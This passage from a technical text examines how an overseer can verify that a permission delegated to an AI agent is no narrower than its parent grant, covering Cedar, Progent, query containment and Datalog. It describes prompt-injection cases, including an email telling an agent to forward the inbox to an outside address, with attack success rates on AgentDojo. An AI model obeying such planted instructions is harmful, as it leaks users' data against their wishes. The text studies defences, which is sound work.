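The formula has to represent errors as well as true and false. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores a rule whose evaluation ends in an error. If that rule is a "forbid", the error can widen the permission.

AWS uses Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify parts of Cedar. By 2024, its engineers had proved in Lean that a matching "forbid" always takes precedence, that Cedar refuses requests by default, and that policies which pass the type check avoid certain run-time errors. They had proved only on paper that the translation into formulas is sound and complete. Torlak's SymCert completes that proof in Lean. The Lean proof also covers the step that turns a solver's answer into a concrete request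 and a finite store of facts. Torlak reports that the proofs caught subtle error-handling bugs during development.

One of SymCert's five verified analyses, `verifyImplies`, checks containment. It takes two sets of policies and either confirms that the second allows every request the first allows, or returns a counterexample. The models and proofs for all five analyses took one working day, because they build on components that had taken more than 600 hours. The guarantee depends on the SMT solver, which Torlak assumes to be correct. AWS runs a separate Rust program in production, which engineers test daily against the Lean version on random inputs.

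### Running times

The 2024 paper measured how long it takes to check whether a rewritten set of policies still allows the same requests, which means checking containment in both directions. For three sample applications, the engineers split rules that covered several actions into one rule per action. In the faulty versions, they also added a new action as a member of one of the old actions, so the original rule covered the new action but the rewritten rules did not. Each time is the median translation time plus the median solving time.

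| Application | Correct rewrite | Faulty rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Code repositories | 61 ms | 71 ms |
| Document sharing | 45 ms | 55 ms |
| To-do lists | 120 ms | 134 ms |

Evaluating one request took a median of 4 to 5 microseconds in the document-sharing application, so comparing the policies takes roughly ten thousand times as long as applying them once. The delay matters little if an overseer compares policies once per delegation, but it would slow down an enforcement point that repeated the comparison for every request.

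Torlak's newer measurements cover eight sample applications with between 2 and 15 policies each. The median query took under 20 milliseconds to generate and under 40 to solve. Analyzing a whole application takes many queries, because the tool compares policies pair by pair and for each permitted combination of types and actions. The to-do application needed 195 queries and about four seconds. The tool found likely mistakes in three of the eight applications. The measurements show that ordinary comparisons are fast, but all of these policy sets are small and written as examples, so we can't tell how quickly the times grow with larger sets. Cedar's comparison problem is still at least coNP-complete, since its conditions include "and", "or" and "not".

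### Policy comparison for agents

AWS released its policy comparison tool as open source in June 2025. *Introducing Cedar Analysis* lists four results the tool can give when it compares a new set of policies with an old one: equivalent, less permissive, more permissive and incomparable. If the old set is the parent grant and the new set is the child, "less permissive" means the child is strictly narrower, and "equivalent" means each contains the other. An overseer who requires only containment can accept either result. "Incomparable" means each set allows something the other denies, so the overseer has to reject the child even if it removes far more than it adds. The tool gives a separate result for each combination of user type, action and resource type, and the overseer can accept the child only if every result is "equivalent" or "less permissive".

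In AWS's worked example, a photo application lets people view their own photos and any public image. A developer splits the rule into two "permit" rules and a "forbid" rule for private files. The tool reports that the new set is less permissive. The "forbid" rule overrides both "permit" rules, so owners can no longer see their own private photos. Moving the exception for private files into the rule for public images makes the new set equivalent to the original.

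AWS now also applies Cedar to agents. Its AgentCore service places a gateway between an agent and its tools that blocks every tool call no Cedar policy permits. Administrators can describe a policy in plain English and have a language model translate it into Cedar. Cedar's analysis then checks for errors, such as a rule that permits everything or contains an impossible condition. When an administrator attaches policies to a gateway, the service checks the whole set and rejects it if, for example, a "forbid" rule entirely cancels a "permit" rule.

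Such checks find logical mistakes in an administrator's policies, and the comparison tool shows how an edit changes them. Neither checks a grant that one agent passes to another, but the comparison would be the same with the parent grant in place of the old policy and the delegated grant in place of the edited one. Niyikiza's draft for delegation tokens would allow this, because an appendix names Cedar as a language an extension could use.

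### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver to control how an agent's permission changes while it works. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. The rules allow or forbid calls to particular tools, with conditions on the arguments. Before an update takes effect, the solver Z3 checks whether the new policy is contained in the old one. If it is, the system applies the update automatically. Otherwise the update counts as an expansion and needs approval, even if it removes five tools and adds only one.

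In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy only lets the agent search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The next policy adds tools for reading mail and posting to Slack, and the solver classifies it as an expansion. Once the agent has learned that the user's Slack name is "alice", a further update limits posts to that recipient, which is a narrowing and needs no approval. One of the recent messages then contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. If the language model follows this instruction and proposes to add `send_email`, the solver detects another expansion.

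The solver cannot distinguish the useful expansion from the malicious one, because both add tools in response to text in an email. An approver, which may be a person or a fixed rule, has to decide whether to allow the expansion. Shi and colleagues tested several approvers on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the data the agent reads. The agent ran on GPT-4o, which also wrote the policies.

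| Configuration | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, never updated | 2.5% |
| Every update accepted automatically | 1.0% |
| Person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Automatically refusing every expansion allowed slightly fewer attacks than accepting every one. On a second benchmark, ASB, attacks succeeded 70.3% of the time without a defence and 3.9% of the time with Progent, again with every update accepted.

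The headline results of 1.0% and 3.9% therefore provide little evidence about the containment check. In those tests, the system accepted an update whether the solver classified it as a narrowing or an expansion, so the improvement came from the policies the language model wrote. The check's main measured benefit is that it saves reviewers work. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a reviewer could ignore the other 94% without any risk of missing an added permission.

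The guarantee is also relative to the agent's initial policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's protection depends on correct and complete policies, which are hard to write by hand. It also warns that malicious text in a tool's output may cause an update to relax the restrictions. The solver turns such an update into a request for approval, but a careless approver can still accept it.

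Shi and colleagues also tested a system with one coordinating agent and six specialists, where Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. They mention that each agent could have its own policy, but they applied one policy to the whole system because all the agents worked for the same user. The experiment therefore did not test whether each specialist's permission was narrower than the coordinator's.

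One of the paper's containment claims is wrong as stated. Progent lets an organisation set a generic policy for every task, which the system checks first. If the generic policy neither allows nor forbids a call, the task's policy decides. Shi and colleagues conclude that the combined policy is contained in the generic one. But they define a policy's permission as the calls it allows, and a policy on its own blocks any call it does not mention. In the AgentDojo tests, the generic policy allowed certain read-only tools and forbade nothing. A task policy that allows sending email would add calls that the generic policy alone would block, so the combined policy would be broader than the generic one. The design does guarantee that a task policy cannot restore a call the generic policy explicitly forbids.

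## Rules that join several facts

Many permissions depend on a search through stored records, which Cedar leaves out. Suppose the finance agent may read a document if its customer is in a region assigned to the agent. The request names only the document, so the enforcement point has to look up the document's customer, then the customer's region, then the agent's assignments. We can write the rule like this:

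`may_read(D) if customer(D, C), region(C, R), assigned(finance, R)`

Capital letters are variables, lower-case words are fixed values, and commas mean "and". The rule allows reading D if some customer C and region R make all three conditions true.

A rule that joins several facts is a conjunctive query. It lists facts that must all hold and has no "or", "not" or recursion. Chandra and Merlin (1977) defined this class in *Optimal Implementation of Conjunctive Queries in Relational Data Bases* and observed that it covers a large share of the questions people ask of databases. One of their examples finds every department that sells both pens and pencils. In SQL, the standard database language, conjunctive queries are plain SELECT DISTINCT statements whose conditions are equalities joined by AND. A policy that allows a request when it satisfies any one of several such rules is a union of conjunctive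 queries.

### Why comparing attributes no longer works

The programs in the previous section compared conditions on a fixed set of attributes, such as the network a request comes from. A conjunctive query also has variables that do not appear in the request, like C and R above, and it can use the same kind of fact several times. A program therefore cannot fix in advance which of the child's conditions to compare with which of the parent's. The formula for a counterexample also needs a quantifier of the kind that Cedar's translator avoids, because the parent refuses a document only if every possible choice of C and R in the database fails.

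The length of a rule is also a poor guide. Chandra and Merlin begin with a query about six unknowns, x1 to x6, with nine conditions: R must relate each of x1, x3 and x5 to each of x2, x4 and x6. If R relates some a to some b, then x1, x3 and x5 can all be a and the others can all be b, which satisfies all nine conditions. The query is therefore equivalent to the single condition that R relates some a to some b. An overseer who saw a parent rule with that one condition and a child rule with these nine might think the child was much narrower, even though both allow exactly the same requests.

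Language models also make mistakes with such rules. *How Can We Shrink the Family of Test Databases?* (Sternbach and Cohen, 2026) cites an industrial study in which language models proposed more than 3,100 rewrites of production queries, and about a third of the rewrites changed the results.

### The frozen-database test

Chandra and Merlin found an exact test that needs only one small database. Suppose the parent and child rules are:

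- Child: `may_read(D) if owner(D, X), trusts(X, X)`
- Parent: `may_read(D) if owner(D, X), trusts(X, Y), trusts(Y, Z)`

The child allows reading a document if its owner is on their own list of trusted people. The parent allows it if the owner trusts someone who trusts someone. The parent has more conditions, so the child may look broader. To find out, a program takes these steps:

1. It replaces each variable in the child with a new, made-up value. D becomes d and X becomes x. This is called freezing the variables.
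2. It enters the child's conditions in an empty database. The database now holds two facts, `owner(d, x)` and `trusts(x, x)`.
3. It runs the parent rule on this database for the request to read d.
4. If the parent allows the request, the child is contained in the parent. If the parent refuses it, the frozen database and the request are a counterexample.

Here the parent allows the request. The owner of d is x, and x trusts x, so both trust conditions hold when Y and Z are x. Turning the frozen values back into variables gives a mapping from the parent's variables to the child's that sends D to D and sends X, Y and Z to X. Under this mapping, each condition of the parent becomes a condition of the child.

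| Parent's condition | After the mapping | In the child? |
|---|---|---|
| `owner(D, X)` | `owner(D, X)` | yes |
| `trusts(X, Y)` | `trusts(X, X)` | yes |
| `trusts(Y, Z)` | `trusts(X, X)` | yes |

To check whether the child is strictly narrower, the program repeats the test with the parent and child swapped. Freezing the parent gives `owner(d, x)`, `trusts(x, y)` and `trusts(y, z)`. The child requires `trusts(x, x)`, which is not in this database, so the child does not let anyone read d. The parent is therefore not contained in the child, and the child is strictly narrower.

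The mapping must send the requested document to itself, because both rules must allow the same request. Suppose the child rule allows messaging a person P if someone trusts P, and the parent rule allows it if P trusts someone. Each rule has a single `trusts` condition, but P is in a different position in each, so neither rule is contained in the other. *Advanced Query Processing* (Suciu, 2026) gives a pair of rules that are equivalent as yes-or-no questions, but neither contains the other when each returns one of its variables.

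A variable in the parent can map to a fixed value in the child, but a fixed value in the parent can only map to itself. *Quantum Computing for Query Containment of Conjunctive Queries* (Gerlach, Köppl and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a query for the names of actors in Los Angeles is contained in a query for the names of people with any recorded profession. The mapping sends the variable for the profession to "actor". There is no mapping in the other direction, because the broader query does not contain "actor".

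The test also gives the right answers for the two invoice policies. The first child's frozen database contains no assigned regions, so the parent refuses the request. The repaired child's condition `assigned(finance, R)` supplies the missing fact.

### Why one database is enough

If there is a mapping from the parent's conditions to the child's, then the child is contained in the parent. In any state of the facts where the child allows a request, some values for the child's variables make all its conditions true. We can give each variable in the parent the value of the child variable it maps to. Each of the parent's conditions is then one of the child's conditions with its values filled in, so it is true, and the parent allows the request too.

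Now suppose the child is contained in the parent. The frozen database is one possible state of the facts, and it contains exactly the facts the child needs to allow the frozen request. The parent must therefore allow the request there too, which requires each of the parent's conditions to match a fact in the frozen database. Each of those facts came from a condition of the child, so turning the frozen values back into variables gives the mapping.

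Chandra and Merlin proved this for equivalence, with one mapping in each direction, and they treated the two directions separately. The textbook chapter *Static Analysis and Optimization* states the containment version and calls it the Homomorphism Theorem, because such a mapping is called a homomorphism.

Checking containment for these rules requires evaluating the parent only once, on a database with as many facts as the child has conditions. Sternbach and Cohen point out that every database system can already do this, so an overseer would not need a special solver.

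### Constraints and missing values

The proof relies on the frozen database being a possible state of the facts. Suppose a parent allows reading a document if its owner is both a manager and active:

- Child: `owner(D, X), manager(X), owner(D, Y), active(Y)`
- Parent: `owner(D, X), manager(X), active(X)`

The frozen database gives the document two owners, x and y, one a manager and the other active, and the parent does not allow the request. If the company's systems allow only one owner per document, this state is impossible and the child is contained in the parent. In that case, the program has to merge x and y into one person before it runs the parent.

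The test can also wrongly reject a child when variables have only a few possible values. Suppose a child requires that X trusts Y, Y trusts Z and Z trusts X, and the parent requires that someone trusts themselves. There is no mapping, because the child has no condition of the form `trusts(X, X)`. But if only two people could ever exist, at least two of X, Y and Z would be the same person, who would trust themselves. In both examples a mapping would still prove containment, so the test remains sound but is no longer complete.

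Missing values are more dangerous because they can make the test unsound. SQL marks an unknown value as null and does not treat two nulls as equal. Suppose the child allows reading any document with an owner record, `owner(D, X)`, and the parent requires that the owner also owns some document, `owner(D, X), owner(E, X)`. With ordinary values the two are equivalent, because E can be D. But if a document's owner is null, the child allows reading it and the parent does not, because the parent has to match the null owner with itself. The program can catch this by putting null in the frozen database for each child variable that appears only once and is not part of the request. Sternbach and Cohen show that one such database is enough for yes-or-no queries. If the answers can contain nulls, a program may need many test databases.

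### How hard it is to find a mapping

A mapping is short, and a program can check it quickly by substituting the variables and looking up each resulting condition in the child. Containment is therefore in NP. It is also NP-complete, which we can see by turning a map-colouring puzzle into a pair of rules. The child has three variables, one for each colour, and six conditions that link every colour to each of the other two:

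`linked(R, G), linked(G, R), linked(R, B), linked(B, R), linked(G, B), linked(B, G)`

The parent has one variable for each country and a condition `linked(U, V)` for each border between countries U and V. A mapping gives every country a colour. Because no colour is linked to itself, neighbouring countries must get different colours. The child is therefore contained in the parent exactly when the map can be coloured with three colours. No known program decides this quickly for every map. Gerlach and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete even when the rules use only one relation with two columns, as they do here.

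The simplest search tries every way to map the parent's variables to the child's terms. Five variables in the parent and six terms in the child give 7,776 possibilities. Fifteen of each give about 4 × 10¹⁷. Checking all of those at a billion per second would take 14 years, but a good search abandons most of them early, and access rules rarely link fifteen variables. *Static Analysis and Optimization* also considers NP-completeness tolerable here, because rules are so much shorter than the data. Gerlach and colleagues, however, write that commercial database systems rely on heuristics and rewriting rules because deciding containment takes so much computation. But those systems would have to decide containment for every query, not once per delegation.

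The overseer can also leave the search to the delegating agent, which could send the mapping along with the child grant. The overseer would then only have to check the mapping, however the agent found it. Gerlach and colleagues search for mappings on quantum computers, whose current hardware is noisy and handles only small examples. Their method can miss a mapping, but it never wrongly reports containment, because every "yes" comes with a mapping that an ordinary program can verify. An overseer could also accept a mapping from an unreliable language model if it checked the mapping in the same way.

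### Parents without cycles

The search is fast if the parent's conditions form a tree. To test this, a program repeatedly removes any condition that shares no variables with the others, or whose shared variables all appear in a single other condition. If it can remove every condition, they form a tree and the rule is called acyclic. In `owner(D, X), trusts(X, Y), trusts(Y, Z)`, the last condition shares only Y with the others, so the program can remove it first and then the other two. In `trusts(X, Y), trusts(Y, Z), trusts(Z, X)`, each condition shares both of its variables, but no other condition contains both, so the program can't remove any of them.

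For an acyclic parent, the program lists the facts in the frozen database that could match each condition. It then removes the conditions one at a time. Each time, it deletes from the neighbouring condition's list every fact that has no partner on the removed condition's list. If any fact is left on the last condition's list, the parent allows the request. *Static Analysis and Optimization* credits this kind of method to Yannakakis (1981). If the parent is a chain of twenty conditions and the child also has twenty conditions, the program compares at most 7,600 pairs of facts. If the child has twenty variables, trying every mapping of the chain's twenty unknowns to those variables would take about 10²⁶ attempts.

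Only the parent has to be acyclic; the child may have any shape because the program treats it as data. The requested document doesn't count towards a cycle, since its value is fixed during the test. For example, fixing D reduces the triangle in `owner(D, X), trusts(X, Y), reviewer(D, Y)` to a chain from X to Y. The finance agent's rule, which goes from a document to a customer to a region, is also acyclic. An overseer who wants guaranteed fast checks could require issuers to write parent grants in this form, without placing the same restriction on delegating agents.

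### Policies with several rules

When each policy has several rules, the parent's rules might together cover a child rule that none of them covers alone, as the file-name patterns "0?" and "1?" together covered "??". Sagiv and Yannakakis (1980), in *Equivalences Among Relational Expressions with the Union and Difference Operators*, showed that this cannot happen with conjunctive queries. A union of conjunctive queries is contained in another exactly when each rule of the first is contained in a single rule of the second.

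If a child policy is contained in its parent policy, each child rule is contained in a single parent rule. Freezing a child rule replaces its variables with distinct new constants, which produces a request that the rule allows. The parent policy must also allow this request, so at least one parent rule allows it. By Chandra and Merlin's theorem, that parent rule contains the child rule. A program can therefore check containment by comparing the rules in pairs. If the child has five rules and the parent has eight, it needs at most 40 tests.

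Suppose a parent has one rule for customers in North and another for customers in East, and the child allows documents from customers in any region. The frozen region is neither North nor East, so neither parent rule allows the request, and the child is rejected. As with "crm.*" in Asor's tokens, this is correct as long as the company can add a region. Comparing items one at a time caused false rejections of split number ranges in Niyikiza's tokens, but it causes none here, because conjunctive queries cannot express that two alternatives cover every possibility.

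The result applies to policies written as separate rules. People often put alternatives inside a rule instead, for example "(D's owner or D's reviewer) trusts the agent". To use the pairwise test, a program has to write out every combination as a separate rule. A rule with ten conditions, each with two alternatives, becomes 1,024 rules, and a rule with thirty becomes more than a billion. Bourhis and colleagues describe the same expansion for policies that define helper terms in separate rules. The expansion works as long as no rule refers back to itself.

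Sagiv and Yannakakis proved that deciding equivalence with such nested alternatives is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. A problem in this class is to decide whether every choice of one kind has a choice of another kind that works for it. Here, for every combination of the child's alternatives, there must be a combination of the parent's alternatives and a mapping. The class includes NP and coNP and lies within PSPACE. Most theorists believe its hardest problems have no short proofs for either "yes" or "no" answers.

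### Order comparisons

Conditions such as "at most" and "before" make the test harder even when each policy has only one rule. Let r(X, Y) mean that account number X has paid account number Y, and suppose both rules govern the same action:

- Child: `r(X, Y), r(Y, X)`
- Parent: `r(X, Y), X ≤ Y`

The child requires two accounts that have paid each other. The parent requires an account that has paid one with the same or a higher number. The child is contained in the parent because one of the two payments must have gone to the account whose number is at least as high. Which payment that is depends on the account numbers. The frozen database contains r(x, y) and r(y, x) but not the order of x and y, so the program has to try each order.

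| Order of the frozen numbers | Fact that satisfies the parent |
|---|---|
| x less than y | r(x, y) |
| x equal to y | r(x, x) |
| x greater than y | r(y, x) |

The mapping that keeps X and Y in place works for the first two orders, and the mapping that swaps them works for the last two. Neither mapping works for all three orders, so no single mapping shows that the child is narrower.

Klug gave a general method in 1988. As Sternbach and Cohen describe it, the program builds one frozen database for every possible order of the child's variables and all the fixed values in both rules, then runs the parent on each. The child is contained in the parent if the parent allows the request in every database. Counting ties, two variables have 3 possible orders, five have 541, and ten have about 102 million, even before adding fixed values.

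Containment now has the form "for every order, there is a mapping", which puts it in Π₂ᵖ. Van der Meyden's *The Complexity of Querying Indefinite Data about Linearly Ordered Domains* gives the matching lower bound. It studies databases in which only part of the order between values is known, and a frozen child rule is such a database. Containment with order comparisons is therefore Π₂ᵖ-complete. A delegating agent can no longer prove that the child permission is narrower with one short mapping, since it may need a different mapping for each order.

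Replacing comparisons between variables with comparisons to fixed numbers doesn't always help. Suppose each person has a clearance level, and passed(X, Y) means that someone at level X has passed a file to someone at level Y:

- Child: `passed(X, Y), passed(Y, Z), X ≥ 5, Z ≤ 5`
- Parent: `passed(A, B), A ≥ 5, B ≤ 5`

In the child, a file goes from level 5 or above to level 5 or below in two steps. If the middle level is 5 or below, the first step satisfies the parent. If it is 5 or above, the second step does. The child is therefore contained in the parent, but again no single mapping works for every middle level.

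The difficulty disappears if the parent sets only upper limits, such as "at most 1,000". The program can then freeze each variable at a separate value just below the highest one the child permits. If the parent permits these values, it also permits lower ones, so the same mapping works in every case. *Semi-interval Comparison Constraints in Query Containment* (2025) identifies classes of comparisons for which a single mapping is always enough, so containment stays in NP. It also identifies cases where a single mapping is not enough but containment is still in NP.

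For other comparisons, Sternbach and Cohen reduce the number of databases to test. If every comparison is with a fixed number, the program only needs values that fall outside as many of the parent's ranges as possible. In one of their examples, the child requires a flagged account numbered between 100 and 200 with a transaction of at least 1,000. The parent requires a flagged account numbered from 150 to 400 with a transaction between 500 and 2,000, and also a flagged account numbered 50 or below. The program can choose account 120 and a transaction of 2,500, which fall outside all of the parent's ranges. Testing this one database is enough to decide the question, although the child has six variables and the rules mention eight fixed numbers. In general, a child variable needs at most 2m + 1 values, where m is the number of parent variables that could match it.

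The number of databases can still grow exponentially, because the program may have to combine the values of different variables. Sternbach and Cohen reduce the number further by varying unrelated parts of the child separately. In an example with four amounts and two values to test for each, this takes 4 databases instead of 16. Finding the best way to divide a rule is NP-complete, but any division that meets their conditions gives the right answer, so a program can use a quick guess.

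An overseer can also keep the single-mapping test and accept the child only if its comparisons imply the parent's comparisons after the mapping. This is sound for any order comparisons and stays in NP, but it rejects the payment and clearance examples even though the child is narrower in both.

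## Rules that refer to themselves

A conjunctive query needs a separate condition for each link it follows in a chain of facts, so a rule that follows five trust links needs five `trusts` conditions. Many permissions depend on chains that can be any length. Companies put groups inside other groups and grant access to the outermost one. A manager may see the records of everyone below them, at any level. An agent may delegate a task to a second agent, which delegates part of it to a third. To cover every length with conjunctive queries, an administrator would have to write infinitely many rules.

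Two rules are enough if the second may refer to the relation it defines:

- `in(A, G) if member(A, G)`
- `in(A, H) if in(A, G), inside(G, H)`

Two rules define which groups an agent is in. The first puts an agent in every group of which it is a direct member. The second puts an agent that is in group G into any group that contains G. The second rule is recursive because it uses group membership to define group membership. Datalog is a language for writing such rules.

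### Running a program to its fixed point

A Datalog program uses stored relations, such as `member` and `inside`, whose facts are in the database, and derived relations, such as `in`, whose facts come from rules. A rule's conditions may use either kind of relation but may not contain "not", and every variable on the left of the rule must also appear in at least one condition.

A computer evaluates a program by applying every rule in every possible way, adding the results to the facts, and repeating until a round produces nothing new. The final set of facts is the program's fixed point. For example, a program might have the two rules above and a third, `may_read(A, D) if in(A, G), grant(G, D)`. In its database, agent7 is a member of Billing, Billing is inside Finance, Finance is inside Staff, and Staff may read the handbook. Someone has also put Staff inside Billing by mistake, which creates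 a loop.

| Round | New facts |
|---|---|
| 1 | `in(agent7, billing)` |
| 2 | `in(agent7, finance)` |
| 3 | `in(agent7, staff)` |
| 4 | `may_read(agent7, handbook)` |
| 5 | none |

In round 4 the loop produces `in(agent7, billing)` again, but that fact is already there, so nothing changes. Evaluation always ends because rules cannot create new names. With 100 agents and 50 groups there are at most 5,000 possible `in` facts, and every round except the last adds at least one fact.

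If the policy stays fixed and only the database grows, evaluation takes polynomial time. If the policy can grow too, it may need relations with many columns, and a relation with 20 columns has over a million possible facts even with only two values. Krötzsch (2025), in *Database Theory*, classifies evaluation as P-complete in the size of the data, meaning as hard as any problem in P, and as complete for exponential time when the policy also varies.

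### Recursive policies in use

SecPAL is an authorization language that Microsoft researchers presented in 2007 for organisations that share computing resources. In *Design and Semantics of a Decentralized Authorization Language*, Becker, Fournet and Gordon describe a file server that accepts statements from its users through the phrase "can say". Under the server's rule, X can say that Y can read a file if X can read a folder that contains the file and the file is not marked confidential. Alice can read the folder /project, and she lets a computing cluster read /project/data for a limited time. The cluster then lets one of its machines, Node23, read the same data. To decide whether Node23 can read the data, the server applies its rule twice, first with Alice as X and then with the cluster as X.

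A SecPAL policy can also cap the length of a delegation chain. In two older languages, XrML and Delegation Logic, people could evade such a cap. Suppose Charlie may say who counts as Alice's friend but may not pass this authority on. Charlie could then declare that every "friend2" is a friend and let Doris say who is a friend2. SecPAL blocks this by accepting Charlie's statement only if it follows from Charlie's own assertions.

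To answer a request, SecPAL's algorithm translates the policy into Datalog with extra conditions on values such as dates and file paths. Becker and colleagues prove that the algorithm always terminates and runs in time polynomial in the number of stored facts.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use Datalog to control AI agents. Their enforcement point, FORGE, records each message, tool call and tool result, along with the earlier events that may have influenced it. One of its policies stops an agent from sending secrets out after reading untrusted text:

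- `tainted(E) if untrusted_input(E)`
- `tainted(E) if depends_on(E, F), tainted(F)`
- `deny(E) if external_send(E), tainted(E), has_secret(E)`

Two more rules define `has_secret` in the same way as `tainted`. Suppose an agent reads a vendor's document that contains hidden instructions, then reads an internal file, and then tries to email an outside address. Both labels reach the email through the chain of events, so FORGE blocks it. The chain can be any length and pass through several agents.

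Palumbo and colleagues tested a policy of this kind on AgentDojo, the benchmark Shi and colleagues used for Progent. They added it to an agent whose prompt already repeated the user's request. Successful attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of tasks completed without an attack also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. In separate customer-service tests, the median decision took less than a millisecond.

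Palumbo and colleagues also propose analysing policies before deployment, for example to find rules that a more general rule makes redundant, but note that these analyses "are not always complete for fully recursive policies". No algorithm can remove this limit, because finding redundant rules requires checking containment, which is undecidable for recursive policies.

### Turning grammars into policies

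Shmueli (1993), in *Equivalence of Datalog Queries Is Undecidable*, proves this with context-free grammars, having presented a first version in 1987. A context-free grammar is a set of rewriting rules that generates strings of letters. Take a grammar with the letters u and d and two rules:

- S → ud
- S → uSd

Starting from S, we can write ud at once, or write uSd and then replace the S inside it. The grammar generates ud, uudd, uuuddd and so on, always with as many u's as d's. A second grammar has three rules:

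- T → ud
- T → uT
- T → Td

The second grammar generates strings of one or more u's followed by one or more d's. A grammar's language is the set of strings it generates. The first grammar's language is contained in the second's, but only the second's includes uud.

To turn a grammar into a policy, we read each letter as a kind of link. Let `u(X, Y)` mean that X reports to Y, which is a step up, and let `d(X, Y)` mean that X has delegated a task to agent Y, which is a step down. Both policies say which agents a person may inspect. Each grammar rule becomes one Datalog rule:

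| Grammar rule | Datalog rule |
|---|---|
| S → ud | `s(X, Y) if u(X, M), d(M, Y)` |
| S → uSd | `s(X, Y) if u(X, M), s(M, N), d(N, Y)` |
| T → ud | `t(X, Y) if u(X, M), d(M, Y)` |
| T → uT | `t(X, Y) if u(X, M), t(M, Y)` |
| T → Td | `t(X, Y) if t(X, M), d(M, Y)` |

The child policy lets X inspect Y if the program derives `s(X, Y)`, and the parent policy does if the program derives `t(X, Y)`. Suppose Dana reports to Eve, Eve reports to Finn, Finn has delegated a task to agent1, and agent1 has delegated part of it to agent2. The database is then a single chain whose links are labelled u, u, d, d in order.

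| Request | Links on the path | Child | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eve inspects agent1 | ud | allows | allows |
| Dana inspects agent1 | uud | refuses | allows |
| Eve inspects agent2 | udd | refuses | allows |
| Dana inspects agent2 | uudd | allows | allows |

In any database, each policy lets X inspect Y exactly when the links on some path from X to Y form a string that the policy's grammar generates, because each Datalog rule joins paths end to end in the same way that the corresponding grammar rule joins strings.

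The child's policy is therefore contained in the parent's exactly when the child's language is contained in the parent's. First, suppose every string of the child's grammar is also a string of the parent's. In any database, whenever the child's policy lets X inspect Y, some path from X to Y spells a string of the child's grammar. The parent's grammar also generates that string, so the parent's policy allows the request too.

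Suppose the child's grammar generates some string that the parent's does not. We build a database that is a single chain of new names whose links spell that string. The child allows the first name to inspect the last. The parent does not allow this, because the only path between the two names spells that string. The child is therefore not contained in the parent.

A program that could decide containment for every pair of Datalog policies could therefore decide it for every pair of context-free grammars, which has long been known to be impossible. Shmueli's own construction differs only in storing the letters as data in a single three-column relation, so that the policies mention no fixed values.

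The result for grammars comes from the halting problem. For any computer program and input, one can write a grammar that generates every string except a complete record of a run that halts. It generates every string that contains a mistake, such as a wrong first line or a step that does not follow from the one before. If the program never halts, no complete record exists, so the grammar generates every string. A method that could decide whether any grammar generates every string could therefore decide whether any program halts, and Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for all programs.

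In this argument, the first language is the set of all strings. The matching child policy allows X to inspect Y if any path leads from X to Y. So containment is undecidable even when the child is a very simple recursive policy, as long as the parent can be any Datalog policy.

Strict narrowness is undecidable even when containment is obvious. Suppose a parent has the rule `allow(X, Y) if s(X, Y)`, where `s` and `t` now stand for any two recursive relations, and the child adds a condition: `allow(X, Y) if s(X, Y), t(X, Y)`. The child is contained in the parent, because an extra condition can only remove permissions. It is strictly narrower exactly when the new condition refuses some request that the parent allows, which means `s` is not contained in `t`. No program can decide, for every recursive policy, whether an added condition has any effect. Shmueli credits the observation behind this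 result to Gaifman.

### Refuting and confirming containment

A program can search for counterexamples without trying every possible database. It unfolds the child's recursion into an endless list of conjunctive queries, one for each way the child can allow a request. In the example, the first query requires links that spell ud, the second uudd, and the third uuuddd. The program freezes each query and runs the parent on the result, as in the frozen-database test. If the child is broader, the parent eventually refuses a request that the child allows, and the frozen database where this happens is a counterexample.

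If the child is narrower, this search never ends. For the two policies above, a short proof shows containment, since every string of the first grammar is some u's followed by some d's, and the second grammar generates all such strings. But every sound check for Datalog must leave some narrower children unconfirmed. If a sound check could confirm them all, an overseer could run it alongside the search for counterexamples. One of the two would always finish, so together they would decide containment, which no program can do.

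### Recursion on one side only

When only one of the policies is recursive, the question is decidable, but the cost depends heavily on which one it is.

Suppose the parent is the group policy from the start of the section and the child covers only one level of nesting:

`may_read(A, D) if member(A, G), inside(G, H), grant(H, D)`

The frozen database holds `member(a, g)`, `inside(g, h)` and `grant(h, d)`. Running the parent on it produces `in(a, g)`, then `in(a, h)`, then `may_read(a, d)`, so the child is contained in the parent. The test is exact for the same reason as before. Whenever the child allows a request, the database contains a copy of the frozen facts, perhaps with some names merged. Datalog has no "not", so extra facts and merged names never invalidate the parent's derivation.

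Checking each child rule takes one run of the parent, and for a fixed parent that run takes time polynomial in the size of the child rule. An overseer could therefore let issuers write recursive parent grants and require delegating agents to write child grants without recursion. But such a child grant can only cover chains of the lengths it lists.

With a recursive child and a non-recursive parent, the program has to cover infinitely many frozen databases. Take the group policy as the child and this rule as the parent:

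`may_read(A, D) if member(A, G), grant(H, D)`

The parent only requires that A belong to some group and that some group have access to D. Every unfolding of the child begins with a `member` condition for A and ends with a `grant` condition for D, so the parent always allows the request. If the parent also required `inside(G, K)`, the child's shortest unfolding, `member(A, G), grant(G, D)`, would be a counterexample.

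An algorithm can check all the unfoldings together by treating each as a tree that shows which rules the child used and where. It builds a tree automaton, a simple machine that reads a tree from the leaves upwards and keeps only a fixed amount of information about what it has read. The automaton accepts a tree if no parent rule matches it anywhere, so if it accepts none of the child's trees, the child is contained in the parent. The automaton has to record every way part of a parent rule matches the part of the tree it has read. There can be exponentially many of these partial matches, and so double exponentially many sets of them.

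Chaudhuri and Vardi worked out the costs in the 1990s, and Bourhis and colleagues list them:

| Child | Parent | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rules without recursion | Any Datalog | One run of the parent per child rule |
| Any Datalog | Union of conjunctive queries | Complete for double exponential time |
| Datalog with at most one derived condition per rule | Union of conjunctive queries | Complete for exponential space |
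| Any Datalog | Non-recursive Datalog with helper rules | Complete for triple exponential time |
| Any Datalog | Any Datalog | Undecidable |

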